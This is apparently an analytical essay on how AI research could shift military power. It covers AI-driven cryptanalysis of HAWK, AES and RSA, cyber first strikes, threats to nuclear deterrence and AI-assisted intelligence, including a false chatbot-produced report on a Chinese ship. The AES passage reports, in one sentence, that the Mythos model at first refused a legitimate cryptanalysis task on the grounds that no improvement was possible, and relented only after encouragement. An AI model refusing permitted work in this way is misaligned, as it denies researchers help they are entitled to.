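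A lead in AI adds little against badly defended hospitals or factories, because attackers can already break into these with a free model. It matters more against military and intelligence networks whose operators have fixed the easily exploited weaknesses, because attackers may then need flaws that nobody else has found.

### AI as a code-breaker

Encryption can fail because a program uses a sound cryptographic algorithm carelessly or because the algorithm's mathematics is weak. Mythos had already found many errors in how programs use these algorithms when Anthropic's researchers set it to look for weaknesses in the mathematics.

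Their first target was HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer confirm that a message or software update comes from the right sender. HAWK is a candidate for a US standard in post-quantum cryptography, so it is designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use. It had survived two years of expert review. A team of Mythos agents worked on it for about 60 hours, supervised by a researcher who knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this type of code. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it. The attack cut the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, though they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength.

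The second target was the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects most internet traffic by scrambling data in repeated rounds. Cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos at first refused to try, on the grounds that nobody could improve on existing attacks. After several messages of encouragement, it found an attack on a seven-round version that was 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one. The full cipher has ten rounds, and even the seven-round version is safe in practice, because an attacker would need 2¹⁰⁵ encrypted messages of their own choosing.

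Both efforts succeeded, and each result cost about $100,000. That is far more than the few hundred dollars Generous and colleagues imagined for a thousand AI attempts at factoring, but a tenth of the roughly $1 million they imagined for a single human attempt that was unlikely to succeed.

Mythos found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was right, because nobody can run an attack that needs 2¹⁰⁵ messages. The HAWK attack was easier to check because the researchers could run it and see whether it recovered the key. This difference favours attackers, since an intelligence agency wants only attacks it can run, and those are easy to check. Defenders also have to judge the theoretical ones, to decide which codes to retire before someone improves the method.

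### What happened to RSA

RSA, a public-key system from 1977, helps secure websites, software updates and banking. Its public key is the product of two large secret prime numbers. Anyone who can factor the product can work out the private key and use it to forge signatures or read messages sent to its owner.

In September 2026, researchers from the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria found a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring the key. For 1024-bit keys, their attack took the equivalent of one processor core running for 1,380 years, compared with at least 500,000 years for factoring, according to Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). They spread the work across an academic cluster and finished in a few months. However, the attacker needs temporary access to a device that will apply the private key to any number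 sent to it without first adding padding, the fixed data that most systems include before signing. The researchers wrote all their code without AI.

In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with researchers from the same two institutions, weakened the protection that padding gives. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, explains that padding no longer helps if the attacker controls about half or more of the block to be signed. The agents also found a more efficient way to factor many keys of the same length together, which cuts the average work for each additional 1024-bit key by a factor of 30.

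Neither result threatens the keys of 2048 bits or more that banks and messaging services use. Even the September attack would need about 2⁹⁰ steps for a 2048-bit key and 2⁶⁵ for a 1024-bit one, which makes the longer key about 33 million times harder to attack. The danger is to old equipment that still accepts short keys and to old messages that short keys protected. A spy who factors the key that protected a message sent in 2008 may be able to read it, although forging a signature would not reveal its contents.

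AI can also help break codes without discovering a new method. In September, the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis used Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. The effort took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips, and produced no faster method for longer keys.

### Broken assumptions and unbroken codes

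In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science, with a computer-checked proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of short conditions, and held that the worst-case time to solve it grows exponentially with n. The refutation shows that some method's worst-case time grows more slowly than that.

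RSA has never depended on the exponential time hypothesis, even though a code-breaker can write the search for a secret key as a 3-SAT problem. Factoring methods that take less than exponential time have existed for decades, and engineers choose key lengths to allow for them.

A method that is faster than brute force on enormous problems may be slower at the sizes people use. Suppose a new method took 2 to the power n/log₂n steps for a problem with n variables, and that describing a search for a 128-bit AES key took 20,000 variables. The method would need about 2¹⁴⁰⁰ steps, while trying every possible key takes only 2¹²⁸. These figures are illustrative, but the difficulty is general. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) makes the same point about the more sweeping possibility that P = NP, whose effect on encryption would depend on how efficiently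 anyone could solve NP problems in practice.

On 30 November, Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had found a quantum method for attacking problems about lattices, the many-dimensional grids behind two US post-quantum cryptography standards. The method is faster than earlier ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), it would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

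OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a more serious discovery days later. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They said the public faced no immediate threat and the US post-quantum standards were unaffected, but they withheld the methods. Both companies now plan to replace their own vulnerable codes by the first half of 2027, several years early. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA had already called the discoveries a "significant threat", while a joint statement with two other US agencies found no "immediate and widespread" threat.

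Neither the companies nor the government identified the codes. Several cryptographers suspect P-256, an elliptic-curve standard used in slightly more than half of newly issued website certificates, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*. Google and Mozilla are abandoning it, though the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi sees no sign that they think anyone can break it in practice today. Companies rarely make such an expensive change several years early for a purely theoretical result, so the move is the best evidence yet that AI research could break codes in use.

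### Traffic stored for later

A state can record encrypted messages now and read them once it learns how. The NSA says that adversaries are already doing this. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the danger as an inequality. A secret is at risk if

s + m > b

where s is the number of years it must stay secret, m is the number of years until its owner moves to a safe code, and b is the number of years until someone can break the old one. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to protect the key exchange in their most important systems, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, so m is about four. If b were ten, messages sent just before the deadline would be exposed if they had to stay secret for more than six years. The names of agents and the designs of weapons must stay secret for much longer.

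Planners have mostly expected the time left before current encryption can be broken to depend on quantum computers, large machines that outsiders can watch improving. AI research makes that time harder to predict. A new mathematical method could suddenly make the encryption breakable on ordinary computers, and its owner would have no reason to announce it.

New traffic is increasingly safe from quantum code-breaking. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reported that most human traffic on its network used post-quantum encryption, and Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives a figure of 73 percent for December 2026. But nobody can re-encrypt a message that a rival has already copied, so a breakthrough would mainly benefit states with large archives of intercepted traffic. Much of what they read would be out of date, though old messages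 can still reveal who a government's informants are or how far it was willing to compromise in a negotiation.

### Could a cyberattack disarm a rival?

Mitre and Predd's list of wonder weapons includes a cyber first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate in kind. In the deterrence formula, such a weapon would push q, the chance of retaliation, towards zero. The idea is somewhat plausible because rival states use much of the same commercial software. A single unknown flaw could give access to many of their networks at once, and an AI could act on all of them faster than human defenders could respond.

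Weisiger accepts that AGI might outperform humans most at hacking, but doubts that hacking could leave an enemy defenceless. Operators protect critical systems with air gaps, keeping them disconnected from outside networks, and AGI would have no reliable way across. Air gaps sometimes fail. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, reached isolated equipment at an Iranian uranium plant, probably on a removable drive. But an attacker who needs someone to carry in a drive cannot count on reaching every target at the same time.

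Redundancy creates a second problem for an attacker. Suppose a state has ten hacking teams with separate networks and tools, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of disabling each one. If the chances are independent, at least one team survives 40 percent of the time. A flaw common to all ten would improve the attacker's odds, which gives the state a reason to equip its teams differently.

The attacker also can't know these odds in advance. A full rehearsal on the real networks would alert the victim, and a routine update the night before could block the attacker's way in. Even complete success would disable only the victim's cyber forces, leaving it able to respond with missiles and aircraft. An attack on nuclear command systems would put much more at risk.

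The war in Ukraine is the best test so far. On the morning of the 2022 invasion, a cyberattack that Western governments attributed to Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces lost a useful means of communication but kept fighting. Weisiger observes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in this war, where Russia had every incentive to use its full capabilities. The war is strong evidence about what human hackers can do against a well-supported defender, but it cannot show what a much more capable AI would do.

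Defence may be a more practical way than attack to disarm a rival's hackers. Part of a state's cyber arsenal is hidden access to its enemy's networks. Chinese hackers, for example, gained access to US communications, water and power systems in the campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. If AI helps the United States find those intruders and close the flaws they used, China loses part of its ability to retaliate, even if the United States attacks nothing on Chinese soil.

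### Who patches first

Early access to a model like Mythos gives defenders a head start, and its value depends on how fast they repair the flaws they find. US experts estimate that China is perhaps six months behind or less, according to a New York Times article republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Suppose that US companies find 10,000 flaws and a Chinese model able to find the same ones appears six months later. If the companies repair half of the remaining flaws every two months, 1,250 will still be open when the Chinese model appears, compared with about 7,100 if repairing half takes a year.

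The slower rate may be more accurate for power stations and factories, whose older machines are often hard to patch. Finding flaws faster does not help an operator who cannot shut down a turbine to install the repair. Governments can also distribute access badly. In April, Axios found that the main US civilian cyber-defence agency had no access to Mythos, although other parts of the government were already using it. In Britain, the pilot of Project DROMOS used AI to find hundreds of possible flaws in government code, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

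Any government with an early lead also has to choose between using the software flaws it finds for attack and getting them fixed. If the NSA reports a flaw, the software's maker will fix it for everyone, including China. If the NSA keeps it secret, American users remain exposed, and a rival's model may find it within months. A short lead makes secrecy less attractive, because the NSA has exclusive use of the flaw only briefly, while users can remain exposed for years.

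A few months of exclusive access to advanced AI would be most valuable for espionage. A state that copied a rival's archives would keep them after the rival caught up, and hidden access to a network might last for years if nobody found it. A sabotage tool is more likely to lose its value, because it has to stay secret until a war that may come long after the lead has gone.

The US government faced this choice over December's cryptographic weaknesses, and it warned the public. Rivals learned from the warning that weaknesses existed, but not what they were. The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies replied that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.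 They have also tightened security around their strongest models, because anyone who stole one might be able to repeat the work.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already replacing its old codes and can test the new ones before depending on them.

Weapons will take longer to update than websites. The NSA warned that the parts of a device that check whether its software is genuine may be impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. A missile or radar bought with a vulnerable check could keep it for decades unless its owner pays to replace the hardware.

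## Whether a research lead could undermine nuclear deterrence

A state with nuclear weapons can still destroy its enemy's cities even if it is losing the cyber and conventional war. This threat limits what even a far more advanced rival can demand, so the boldest claims about AI and military power depend on the rival being able to remove it. That would require what strategists call a "splendid first strike", a counterforce strike so complete that almost nothing survives to retaliate.

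Pimpale argues that a large lead in AI could make such a strike possible by the mid-2030s. He lists six requirements that the attacker must meet simultaneously. In his view, none is physically impossible, and deterrence has held because meeting them on the necessary scale costs too much.

| Requirement | What better research could improve | What would still stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Find and destroy submarines | Sensors, signal processing, underwater drones | Seawater, cloud, ice and the size of the ocean |
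| Find and destroy mobile launchers | Satellite coverage, image analysis | Tunnels, decoys, mountains |
| Destroy missile silos | Missile accuracy | The missiles may already have left |
| Beat launch on warning | Cyberattacks on warning and command systems | Backup systems, and no chance to rehearse |
| Intercept surviving missiles | Cheaper interceptors | Large salvos, decoys |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Smaller warheads, so less fallout | Leaders' fear of failure |

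Launch on warning means firing missiles as soon as sensors detect an attack, before any warhead has landed. The nuclear taboo is leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all.

Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* works through the engineering of such a strike. It assumes that either the United States or China is well ahead in AI, and treats Russia only as a possible target. Pimpale expects AI to help most with submarines, interception and the nuclear taboo.

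### Finding submarines

In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained why submarines are hard to find. The search may cover tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies mainly listen for submarines, but the ocean is getting noisier as shipping grows. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other.

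Pimpale would search for submarines from space, using synthetic aperture radar. A satellite with this radar combines the echoes it collects along its orbit, which gives it the resolution of a much larger antenna, and it works at night and through cloud. In some conditions it may detect a submarine's wake on the surface, though it cannot detect the submarine itself. The wake is weaker when the submarine is deep and slow.

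Other satellites would use lidar, which times pulses of laser light. Some colours of light travel a fair distance through seawater, and a pulse that hits a hull returns sooner than expected. Lidar could find even a stationary submarine, but only within about 200 metres of the surface and under clear skies. Chinese researchers are trying to reach 500 metres. Neither type of satellite works through sea ice, where Russian and American submarines often operate.

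A satellite sighting also goes out of date quickly. An hour later, a submarine travelling at 5 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 80 square nautical miles. After 12 hours, the circle covers about 11,000. Pimpale therefore wants underwater drones to follow each submarine once a satellite has found it. AI could let the drones do this on their own, but it would not solve their other problems. Batteries limit their range, diesel engines are loud, and on a small hull the sensors sit close to the motor. A crew that suspects a drone is following their submarine can also lead it past friendly ships, which can listen for it.

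Drones could also search for submarines, but only in very large numbers. If each drone could monitor a circle 10 miles in radius, an optimistic assumption for detecting a quiet submarine, covering 10 million square miles would take at least 32,000 of them. The United States would find this easier against China, which keeps its missile submarines in protected waters near its own coast. The Yellow Sea covers about 150,000 square miles, so fewer than 500 drones could cover it, though Chinese ships would be hunting the drones. China would have to search much of the Atlantic and Pacific for American submarines.

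Submarines were not always safe from detection during the Cold War. American microphones on the seabed picked up Soviet submarines passing between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and American submarines then followed them. Pimpale quotes a mid-1980s commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying that the Navy could count the Soviet boats and knew exactly where they were. The United States did not keep this advantage. In 2018 a retired naval intelligence officer said the country could not be sure of finding Chinese missile submarines in a crisis, although these are noisier than Russian ones.

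The analyst Tom Stefanick reviewed the new detection methods in 2025 and concluded that missile submarines would probably remain reliable for at least 20 years. Pimpale accepts that no single technology would expose the submarines, but argues that AI could let one side improve much faster than the other. He estimates that a state with a large enough lead could build a useful detection network in two to four years. A new class of submarine would take at least five to seven years, even with very advanced AI.

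AI could extract more from sensor data by combining faint sonar, radar and magnetic traces that mean little separately. But no algorithm can recover a signal that never reached a sensor. A submarine's magnetic field, for example, weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector must be eight times more sensitive to double its range. A research lead therefore threatens submarines most in shallow, well-mapped seas and least in the deep ocean.

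### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. These are easier to find than submarines, because they are on land and radar satellites can already image moving trucks. Satellites now pass over a given area about every 30 minutes, and a truck driving at 40 miles an hour can travel 20 miles between passes. More satellites would close the gap, and the United States plans to launch the first satellites of a new tracking system in 2028. Pimpale thinks either country could build continuous coverage without a lead in AI.

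AI would help most with analysing the images. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably collects far more data than its analysts can examine. China displays its launchers in parades, so there are plenty of pictures to train a program to recognise them. The program would also narrow down where each launcher might be, so fewer warheads would be needed to hit them all.

States have cheap ways to hide mobile missile launchers. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves, and cloth on top of the mesh blocks cameras. Mountains also block radar, and decoy trucks give an attacker more targets to track. Pimpale estimates that a state could put such measures in place within months, without advanced AI of its own.

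He expects the attacker to respond with satellites that detect exhaust gases seeping through the mesh. The target state would then have to seal and ventilate its tunnels or switch to electric trucks. The result would resemble the huge shelter networks that the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned in the 1980s. The launchers might survive, but they would no longer be cheap or able to hide on ordinary roads.

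In peacetime, the truck-mounted launchers mostly stay in known garrisons, where an attacker could destroy them by surprise without having to track them. A state worried about its submarines could keep more of these launchers on patrol.

### Silos, warning time and the taboo

An attacker already knows where the silos are, but only a very close hit will destroy one. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that improved accuracy had nearly ended the era of mutual assured destruction. They modelled a surprise American attack on Russian forces at a low level of alert and concluded that it could succeed. Pimpale notes that some of their assumptions were optimistic, and Russia's forces were then in much worse condition than they are now. However, American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that Lieber and Press repeated the warning 17 years later.

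In 2017 Lieber and Press also argued that accuracy could make a counterforce strike less deadly. Large warheads exploding at ground level throw up radioactive dust, and a 1986 study estimated that fallout alone from an attack on American silos would kill between 2.2 million and 14.9 million people. According to Pimpale, if a missile could land within 10 to 15 metres of a silo, a 0.3-kiloton warhead, about a fiftieth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, would be enough to destroy it. He estimates that an attack with such warheads would kill tens of thousands of people. Better guidance depends largely on software and signal processing, so AI research could plausibly speed its development.

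Pimpale thinks lower casualties would weaken the taboo. They might, but his estimate applies to a successful strike. If the strike failed, retaliation could kill millions of the attacker's own citizens, however small the attacker's warheads were.

Silo missiles could also escape by launching before the incoming missiles hit. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, while one fired on a low path from a nearby submarine can travel 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes. Such submarine missiles already exist, so Pimpale considers warning time the requirement that depends least on AI. AI might still contribute cyberattacks that delay or confuse the warning and command systems.

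Winter-Levy thinks such a cyberattack would be risky. The attackers would probably have to stay inside some of the world's best-guarded networks for a long time, and discovery could itself start a nuclear crisis. Even a successful attack might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry written instructions from the prime minister on what to do if Britain has been destroyed, and Russia's Perimeter system can pass launch authority to a bunker if the country's leaders are dead or unreachable.

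### Intercepting the survivors

The attacker would also have to stop any missiles it failed to destroy. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to defend the whole country, and Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of hitting a warhead. Firing four at each warhead would stop it about 96 percent of the time, but the interceptors would run out after 11 warheads, and a single surviving submarine could launch 80 or more.

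Most current interceptors reach a missile in space, when it may already have released several warheads and a cloud of light decoys. Pimpale suggests using lasers to tell them apart, because a pulse would knock a decoy off course but barely move a heavy warhead. Hitting the missile in its first few minutes would be better, while its engine is burning brightly and the warheads and decoys are still on board. An interceptor has to be close by to do that, so in the late 1980s American planners proposed keeping thousands of them in orbit, in a programme called Brilliant Pebbles. The programme ended in 1993, and the current US missile defence project, Golden Dome, has revived the idea.

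At any moment, most interceptors in orbit are over the wrong part of the Earth. In Pimpale's example, an attacker needs 10,000 to be sure of having one near any single launch, and 100,000 if a submarine fires ten missiles in quick succession. He guesses that the 100,000 would cost about $20 billion, half for the interceptors and half for launching them. He assumes that launch prices fall from about $1,600 a kilogram to $100, so his guess depends on cheaper rockets as well as on AI. At today's price, launching them would cost $160 billion.

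Whether such a defence makes sense depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to neutralize each dollar the other spends on weapons. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The ratio is then ten to one, and the defence can never keep up because the other side can build more missiles. If AI brings the cost of the interceptor down to $100,000, the ratio falls to one to ten, and building more missiles becomes a losing strategy.

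The cost of defence also depends on how many interceptors each missile requires. Suppose each missile releases nine decoys that the defence cannot tell from the warhead, and the defence fires two interceptors at each object. Stopping a $1 million missile then takes 20 interceptors, which cost $2 million even at the lower price. The defence could use AI to recognise the decoys, but the attacker could also use it to design better ones.

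The ratio is much worse for interceptors in orbit. By Pimpale's figures, each additional missile in a salvo requires another 10,000 interceptors at about $200,000 each, including launch, or $2 billion. A submarine carrying 16 missiles would require $32 billion of interceptors, probably several times the cost of the submarine. Pimpale argues that the defence would face only the few missiles left after a first strike, and that the same interceptors could protect against scattered launches anywhere in the world. This is reasonable if the strike finds nearly every submarine, but submarines are the force most likely to survive, and the defence is least effective against missiles launched together.

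### How complete a strike would have to be

The calculation for ten hacking teams also applies to submarines. Assuming the chances are independent, an attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 10 submarines has a 60 percent chance of destroying them all. With a 99 percent chance against each of 100 mobile launchers, it has a 37 percent chance of destroying all the launchers. Its chance of destroying every submarine and every launcher is 22 percent.

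To be 99 percent sure of destroying all 10 submarines, the attacker would need a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one. For the 100 launchers, the figure is 99.99 percent.

Missile defence can stop some of the warheads launched by forces that a first strike misses, but even one missed submarine would be hard to defend against. If the submarine fires 80 warheads and the defence has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, there is a 55 percent chance that at least one gets through.

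In practice the chances would be correlated, because the same sensors would track all the submarines and a method that worked against one would probably work against the rest. In the extreme case, the attacker would have a 95 percent chance of destroying all 10 and a 5 percent chance of destroying none. Complete success would be more likely than if the chances were independent, but a single flaw in the method would leave the target state with its entire submarine force.

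### Would a leader take the gamble?

Weisiger thinks no rational leader would attack a nuclear-armed rival in the hope of preventing retaliation, because nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and one successful retaliatory strike might do intolerable damage. Research could change the technology behind the first two reasons, but AI has much less influence over the third, which depends on what a country is willing to suffer.

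Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described to 80,000 Hours a hypothetical in which an AI system tells the president, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons are. To act on this, the president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, and then launch hundreds or thousands of warheads under a plan that nobody had ever tested. Winter-Levy added that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when only the United States had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders doubted that the public would accept it.

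Deception would add to the president's doubts. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may be more useful for hiding forces than for finding them. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, uses Geist's phrase for this, a "fog of war machine". The Modern War Institute at West Point gives examples such as inserting false images into a satellite feed or sending out underwater drones that behave like a missile submarine. Even a recording of a submarine played through an underwater loudspeaker might draw searchers away.

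According to Winter-Levy, Geist also argues that some of the tracking problems may be too hard for any computer. This argument is weaker than it once was, because AI has overturned several standard assumptions about hard computing problems this autumn. The argument from deception does not depend on it, because if a decoy and a submarine produce the same readings, more computing power will not help to distinguish them.

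Another reason for doubt is that nuclear weapons are simple, as Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. The first ones contained no computers, and today's are not connected to any network through which an AI could hack them directly. Goldstein and Salib consider the systems that transmit launch orders more exposed.

One reply from those who take the danger seriously is that a strike need not be perfect. US policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Under this approach, even a partial improvement in tracking has military value, and it may make American threats more believable in a crisis. Many academics disagree, holding that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless because the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the United States.

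Another reply is that the attacker chooses when to strike, while the target state has to be ready every day for decades. The attacker can wait for clear skies and for most of the target's submarines to be in port.

Pimpale also describes how a state could benefit without striking. If it built its satellites and interceptors openly, and its rival became convinced that retaliation would fail, the rival might back down in a dispute rather than test them. This would require less certainty than an attack, because the weaker side might back down even if neither side was sure the system worked. But the rival would see the system coming and would have years to build more missiles or try to sabotage the AI projects behind it.

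The outcome therefore depends on whether one side can build faster than the other can adapt. Pimpale thinks a state with a large enough lead could achieve nuclear superiority in two to five years. By comparison, major American weapons programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver anything. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could open dangerous "windows" before rivals adapted. They worry most about progress in analysing intelligence that a state already collects. Rivals would notice thousands of new satellites, but they would see no outward sign that software had started finding mobile launchers in old satellite data.

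### What happens before anything is built

A government may act on its fear of a disarming weapon long before one exists. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state might even feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

Shanahan (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the mere perception that a state is handing nuclear decisions to AI could be destabilising. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, finds no evidence that any government intends to hand over these decisions directly.

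China's recent behaviour suggests that it responds to possible threats to its nuclear deterrent well before anyone can carry them out, even when those threats don't depend on AI. By the Pentagon's estimates, its arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025. It has also invested in the satellites and radars it would need to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, reportedly in part because it fears an American first strike. Pimpale mentions a smaller case, in which China objected strongly when the United States deployed a missile defence system called THAAD in South Korea. The system was meant to defend against North Korea, but China thought it might help the United States tell Chinese warheads from decoys.

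The simplest response is a larger arsenal. It works quickly because any competent nuclear state knows how to build more missiles. Pimpale objects that AI would keep lowering the leader's costs while the other side's stayed the same, so the state that was behind would find the race steadily harder to afford. Past arms races slowed partly because both sides had similar costs.

Other responses make an accidental war more likely. A state that doubts its missiles would survive may decide to fire them on warning, and warnings can be false. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was once told by phone in the middle of the night that hundreds of missiles were on their way. A minute before he planned to wake the president, he learned from a second call that it was a false alarm. With 10 minutes of warning instead of 30, a state might not have time to discover that an alarm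 is false.

The same fear could lead governments to let lower-ranking officers order a launch, in case an attack killed their leaders. Goldstein and Salib also imagine more states building "dead hand" systems, which would launch automatically unless they regularly received a signal not to. If such arrangements carried a 1 percent chance of accidental war each year, the chance over 20 years would be 18 percent. A government might accept that risk to prevent a disarming strike, even if the strike was never feasible.

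Uncertainty can also restrain states. The Modern War Institute observes that leaders who cannot tell how good their rival's sensors are may build more weapons and spy more aggressively, but an attacker's own doubts give it a reason not to strike. The arms race and higher alert levels could begin as soon as people believe the forecasts, while the restraint probably matters mainly once a leader is considering an attack. Lalwani therefore advises governments to be careful when they talk about racing to build AI wonder weapons.

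### Attacks that nobody can trace

AI research could also weaken deterrence by making attackers harder to identify, even if nuclear forces remain intact. Generous and colleagues point out that the threat of retaliation deters an aggressor only if the aggressor expects to be identified. A country that launched a nuclear attack on the United States could not expect to stay anonymous, because satellites detect missile launches and scientists can analyse the debris of an explosion. AI might lead to weapons that are much harder to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks or slow-acting biological weapons. It could also produce convincing disinformation that blames someone else.

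In the deterrence formula, this lowers q, the chance of retaliation. Suppose an attack is certain to succeed and is worth 20 to the aggressor, retaliation is worth −100, and not attacking is worth 0. If the victim has a 95 percent chance of identifying the culprit and retaliating, the aggressor expects to lose 75 by attacking. If that chance falls to 10 percent, the aggressor expects to gain 10, so the victim's arsenal no longer deters the attack even though it is as powerful as before.

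However, secrecy limits what the aggressor can gain. A state that wants its rival to give up territory or leave an alliance has to say so, and the rival then knows whom to suspect. An untraceable weapon is therefore better suited to weakening a rival than to coercing it. And if only one state has AI good enough to design such a weapon, that state will be the obvious suspect.

This protection disappears as the technology spreads. Fearon, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI's potential to put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups is more dangerous than any effect it could have on the nuclear balance. If dozens of states and groups could have carried out an attack, the victim might never be confident enough about who was responsible to retaliate, or might retaliate against the wrong one.

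States would then have to rely more on deterrence by denial. Vaccines, disease surveillance and well-maintained software reduce the damage from an attack no matter who is responsible.

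## Intelligence: learning what rivals are doing and planning

AI could help an intelligence agency process more of what it collects, infer hidden facts from data that anyone can obtain, and forecast what other governments will do. Armed forces already use AI every day to process what they collect. Companies sell inferences drawn from open data, though outsiders can check few of their claims. Researchers have measured forecasting more carefully than the other two uses, but only on questions about public events.

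### Processing more of what an agency collects

Fortune (2024) describes an early attempt to process more data than analysts could read. A Silicon Valley company analysed unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking for the US government, and its results far exceeded those of human analysts working alone.

The newer systems merge many kinds of data. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, an intelligence official says that a decade ago only specialists had this kind of imagery. Operators now share a picture that draws on dozens or even thousands of sources and updates every 15 minutes. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, cites the April 2026 rescue of a downed F-15 pilot behind enemy lines as an example of what such a picture allows. The rescue also needed cyber support and close coordination,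 so it is hard to know how much AI contributed.

Faster processing leaves people with more to check. If an analyst spends nine hours finding a target and one hour checking it, an AI that finds targets instantly lets the analyst handle ten times as many, but the analyst then spends all ten hours checking. In August 2026 The Decoder reported that the US military had used AI to pick thousands of targets and had missed a note that one of them was a school. Shanahan, the retired Air Force general, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

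### Why an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms

Checking matters most when an agency is looking for something rare. Suppose 10,000 merchant ships cross a region in a year, and 10 of them carry parts for nuclear weapons. An AI system flags 99 percent of the guilty ships and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the innocent ones. It will flag about 10 guilty ships and 100 innocent ones, so ten of every eleven alarms are false. In general,

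share of alarms that are real = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

where r is the share of ships that are guilty, d is the chance of flagging a guilty ship, and f is the chance of flagging an innocent one.

Raising d to 100 percent would barely help, because nearly all the errors are innocent ships flagged by mistake. Cutting f to 0.1 percent would make about half of the alarms real. A second check of the 110 flagged ships, as accurate as the first, would do even better, leaving about 10 guilty ships and one innocent one.

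But the second check has to make different mistakes from the first. Another chatbot reading the same ambiguous manifest may well misread it the same way, while an inspector who opens the container will not. Human reviewers may also become less independent if they all rely on AI. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* describes an Air Force Research Laboratory paper arguing that widespread use of language models makes people reason more alike.

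An agency can tolerate many false alarms if each one only leads it to point a camera at a ship, but it needs much stronger evidence before sending armed men aboard.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and the military had used AI in preparing it, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story published on 18 September.

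Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's findings that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

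Four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked at the report more closely only at that point. They found that a chatbot had helped produce it and had got the cargo wrong, and they stopped the operation. CNN's sources described the report as "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". China could have responded to a boarding in many ways short of war, but an armed clash was a real possibility.

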